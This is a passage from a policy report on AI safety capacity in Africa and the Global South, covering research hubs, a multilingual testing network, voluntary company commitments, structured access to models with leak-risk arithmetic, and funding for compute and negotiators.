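*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a five-point plan that includes policy that prioritizes the human rights of the most vulnerable, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Most of this needs government support, which seems to be weak. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read speeches, press releases and national AI strategies from across Africa and conclude that governments there pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. These statements may not reflect how governments will spend money, since ministers seeking investment have an obvious reason to emphasise the opportunities. But if they do, the plan lacks its most natural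 sponsor.

The closest thing so far to the proposed institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town in late 2025. The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research group, and Canada and Britain fund it through AI4D. It is the first AI4D laboratory devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. Its safety work aims to make AI systems reliable, and its security work aims to defend them against attack, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub also plans to build tools that detect risks in several African languages, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. These tools would cover part of the plan's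 fourth point. As a university laboratory, though, the hub can't represent a government in the network of safety institutes.

The hub's aims are modest. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. These appear to be targets rather than results. The initiative's *About the Hub* lists 15 places for honours students (in South Africa, honours is a year of study after a first degree), four for master's students and one for a doctoral student. This is a reasonable way to teach more people the subject, but it won't soon produce many who can lead research, because one doctoral place yields one new researcher every three or four years.

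By early 2026 the hub had held its launch and started a project on AI harms to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to record and classify these harms. Any lasting effect will depend on a regulator or company using the classification to change something.

Some public education about AI has also begun. The Global Center planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and registered more than 1,000. Its researchers also surveyed 3,095 South Africans about AI and found that around two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what the term means. A course of that size makes little difference to public understanding, but later campaigns can use the survey as a baseline.

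Critics also complain that inclusion efforts hand out token seats. The Global Center on AI Governance reports 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts, more than 70 speaking engagements and citations in 97 independent sources, but these figures measure presence. There is better evidence of influence: its chief executive, Rachel Adams, was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy, and FCDO reports that AI4D grantees helped draft the strategies of six African countries. However, the African Union's strategy is not binding, and if Iluobe and Selvan are right, the national strategies mostly concern growth. People connected to the hub have helped write government policy but have not yet made safety a priority in it.

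The funders' chosen measure won't settle the matter. AI4D judges its influence on policy by how many countries in Africa and Asia improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center produces with AI4D funding. More than 150 researchers collected the evidence for the second edition, so the scores aren't necessarily biased. Even so, the same donors fund the work, the organisation that does much of it and the index used to judge it. An outside group could check the results cheaply by comparing drafts of a national strategy from before and after grantees gave their advice.

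### A network for countries without a safety institute

Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argues that many countries won't have their own safety institute soon, and that independent organisations can do part of an institute's work because they see how people use AI locally. This is the idea behind the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which Aneja launched with four partner organisations at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Global Center counts fifteen members, including Masakhane's language hub and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute. At least one of them, Cognizant's AI laboratory, belongs to an American company.

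Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects that Aneja announced for the first year. The members would build tests for AI in many languages, classify harms to women, write guidelines for governments that buy AI, develop evaluation methods (starting with effects on jobs), and check whether AI tools help doctors and nurses. The work on harms to women overlaps with the hub's, and the Global Center is a partner in both.

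The buying guidelines may be the most useful of the five. A government with no AI industry can't do much to regulate a developer in California, but it can refuse to buy a product that fails a test in the country's languages. Several governments using the same test would have more bargaining power. But a health ministry may have only one supplier, or may get the software free from a donor and so have no purchase to refuse.

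At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what local testing might catch. A phrase that means a pregnant woman's waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss the emergency. Chenai Chair of Masakhane said the organisation works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could repeat and sustain careful, community-led evaluation across thousands of languages. Nobody at the launch had a complete answer, but a partial one is to test the most widely spoken languages first, starting with uses where a mistake could kill someone.

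Two of the speakers raised other doubts. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras is a founding partner, noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate rather than compete. Few specialists are available, and each extra network takes up some of their time with meetings. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant said of companies that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If he is right, better evidence of harm will change little until a regulator or a large customer acts on it.

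### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

At the same summit the Indian government announced two voluntary commitments by AI companies: to publish anonymous, aggregated analyses of how people use their systems, and to strengthen the testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that leading frontier developers endorsed them, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that Indian firms including Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket did too.

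The first commitment partly describes what some companies were already doing. Anthropic, for example, was publishing figures for Claude's use by country in 2025. The second is newer. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it non-binding but the first of its kind, and credits years of research and advocacy by language specialists. That makes it one of the better examples of outsiders changing an agenda, even if the companies gave up little by agreeing.

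Its practical effect depends on which languages the companies choose. The leading models already refuse harmful requests about as reliably in Bengali and Swahili as in English, so publishing results for those languages would put little pressure on their developers to improve. Testing in Somali, Yoruba and Hausa would be more demanding, as would testing the Indian signatories' own models, given the wide gap between English and other languages in Sarvam's.

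Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI programme, presented the new network as a way to help companies keep their promises, and its tests for many languages are meant to help them do so. Comparing the languages in which each signatory published safety results in the year before February 2026 and in the year after would show whether the tests are working. No increase in the number of languages would suggest that the commitment had little effect.

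### Access in exchange for safety

Better tests and more researchers would still leave a few companies in control of the most capable models. *Voice and Access in AI*, an Oxford white paper, compares ways for countries that don't lead in AI to get access to it, from building their own models to "structured access", in which they use a model that someone else controls. It also tries to address the security and commercial concerns of countries that have frontier developers. Its three approaches are aligning the two sides' interests, designing institutions that include more countries, and safety assurance, meaning evidence that wider access won't create unacceptable risks. Its near-term steps cover internet connections, national data, AI education and stronger regional bodies.

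*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) proposes a three-part bargain. Countries that lead in AI would redistribute some of the economic gains and help others with technology and training, and all countries would work to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The paper also sets out what countries would need to have in place before they could make good use of the bargain.

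Giving more countries access to powerful AI can also spread its dangers. A system that can design a vaccine may also help to design a pathogen, and most of the knowledge involved is the same. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discussed this problem for an international body that would share frontier AI, and concluded that the body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that had accepted common rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed how to get the benefits of wide access without the risks of proliferation as an open question.

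Access to a model comes in degrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two forms of access for members of a proposed American-led alliance. In the first, people would use the model through the developer's online interface. In the second, the developer would transfer the model to a licensed organisation in another member state, which would give local users access. Inspectors would monitor that organisation as they do nuclear power plants, to prevent it from copying the model or retraining it to do dangerous things. The table adds open weights for comparison.

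| Form of access | Who can cut a country off | What a failure of security would release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's online interface | The developer or its government | Harmful answers, until the developer closes the account |
| Copy held by a licensed local organisation | The licensing authority, if the organisation cooperates | The model itself, permanently |
| Open weights | Nobody | Nothing further, because the model is already public |

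The interface is the safest form of access, and it may be all a clinic or school needs. But it gives a country no control, because the developer can raise the price, or the developer's government can order it to stop serving that country during a dispute.

A local copy gives more independence, but each one is another thing to guard. If every copy has the same independent chance *p* of leaking in a year, and *n* organisations hold one for *t* years, then

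chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If each holder of a copy has a 1% chance of a leak each year, one holder has about a 5% chance of a leak over five years, while twenty holders have about a 63% chance of at least one leak between them. The 1% is invented, and real risks wouldn't be independent or equal, but security that is good enough for one copy may still be far too weak for twenty. A regional host serving several countries would reduce the number of copies needed, but each country would then depend on a neighbour.

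This calculation is a reason to limit the number of copies, but not to give poorer countries less access than richer ones, since a copy in Brussels adds to the total just as one in Nairobi does. Treating them differently requires evidence that one copy would be less secure or that its users would be harder to police. Sometimes that evidence exists. For example, low-income countries have only six incident response teams between them. In such cases, help with security would both reduce the danger and widen access, and the framework is most convincing where it links the two.

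Other parts of the bargain look weaker. If the countries with frontier developers decide which others are ready, "safety" could become the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. The leading countries may also have less to offer than they think, because a government that fails their conditions can download an open-weight model or ask a Chinese supplier, and WAICO exists partly to introduce governments to such suppliers. Conditions on access therefore work only while the restricted models are clearly better than the freely available ones.

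*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* deals with the Global South in a footnote, which compares benefit-sharing with treaties on biodiversity. Under those treaties, companies that profit from a country's plants or microbes owe that country a share of the benefits. Countries with genetic material could bargain because drug companies wanted it. Most countries have nothing comparable that AI developers need, though Congo has cobalt and India has a very large market. The footnote also suggests that rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for safeguards everywhere, because misuse anywhere could harm them. That is probably the strongest basis for a deal, but it would tend to fund security rather than schools.

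Sharing the economic gains from AI avoids the conflict with preventing misuse, because a cash transfer doesn't give anyone a model that could help them build a bioweapon. The drawback is that those who hold the gains must agree to share them.

### Shared computing and funds for capacity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges that setting AI chips aside for the Global South would probably be a poor use of them for now, though it may be right in some cases. Chips need reliable electricity and people to run them, and researchers can rent them remotely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that the obstacles to benefiting from AI are much more fundamental than a lack of access.

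A shared machine for universities is easier to defend. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* describes a three-year project with a budget of 8.37 million Canadian dollars (about US$6 million), meant to build Africa's first AI cluster reserved for university research on development and to pay for cloud access. At $3 an hour per H100 chip, the whole budget would rent about 76 chips for three years, roughly a thousandth of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. That is too little to train a frontier model, but the same money could pay for about 750 experiments of the size priced earlier, each using eight H100s for two weeks. That is a lot of research for a continent with so few AI safety staff. Because the project is for development research in general, its value to safety will depend on whether people who test models can get time on the cluster.

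That budget has been committed, but it may not all be paid. IDRC names the American aid agency USAID as a partner in the project, and FCDO records that USAID agreed to contribute before its "restructure", but the United States has since closed the agency. The planned budget for AI4D as a whole, and the £8 million that AI4D and the Gates Foundation announced for an African languages hub, may also not be paid in full. Finding out how much has reached laboratories requires payment records. Britain lists its own payments in DevTracker, a public database of aid spending, so at least part of the money can be checked.

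Larger funds are mostly still proposals. The UN's Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024. Zeng and colleagues propose development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, citing the Global Environment Facility as a precedent. That facility pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, and governments replenish it every few years. It has lasted for decades, which is encouraging, but its funding depends on how much donors choose to give each time. Zeng and colleagues also want controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data across borders, which would again raise the problem of misuse.

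India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take part meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). This is a sound argument for funding, but it is doubtful that capacity has to come first, because a country can also learn by taking part. Kenya joined the network of safety institutes with much less capacity than the other members, and its joint tests with them are a way to build more.

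Hiring negotiators also costs much less than building computing capacity. Two specialists for each of the 118 states that were outside every major AI initiative in 2024 would cost about $12 million a year at $50,000 each. That is less than AI4D's yearly budget and about 0.2% of the cost of the Horinger data centre. The source of the money matters more than usual, because an adviser paid by the British government would be in an awkward position when negotiating with Britain. A pooled UN fund would avoid most of that problem, provided that no single donor could stop the payments.
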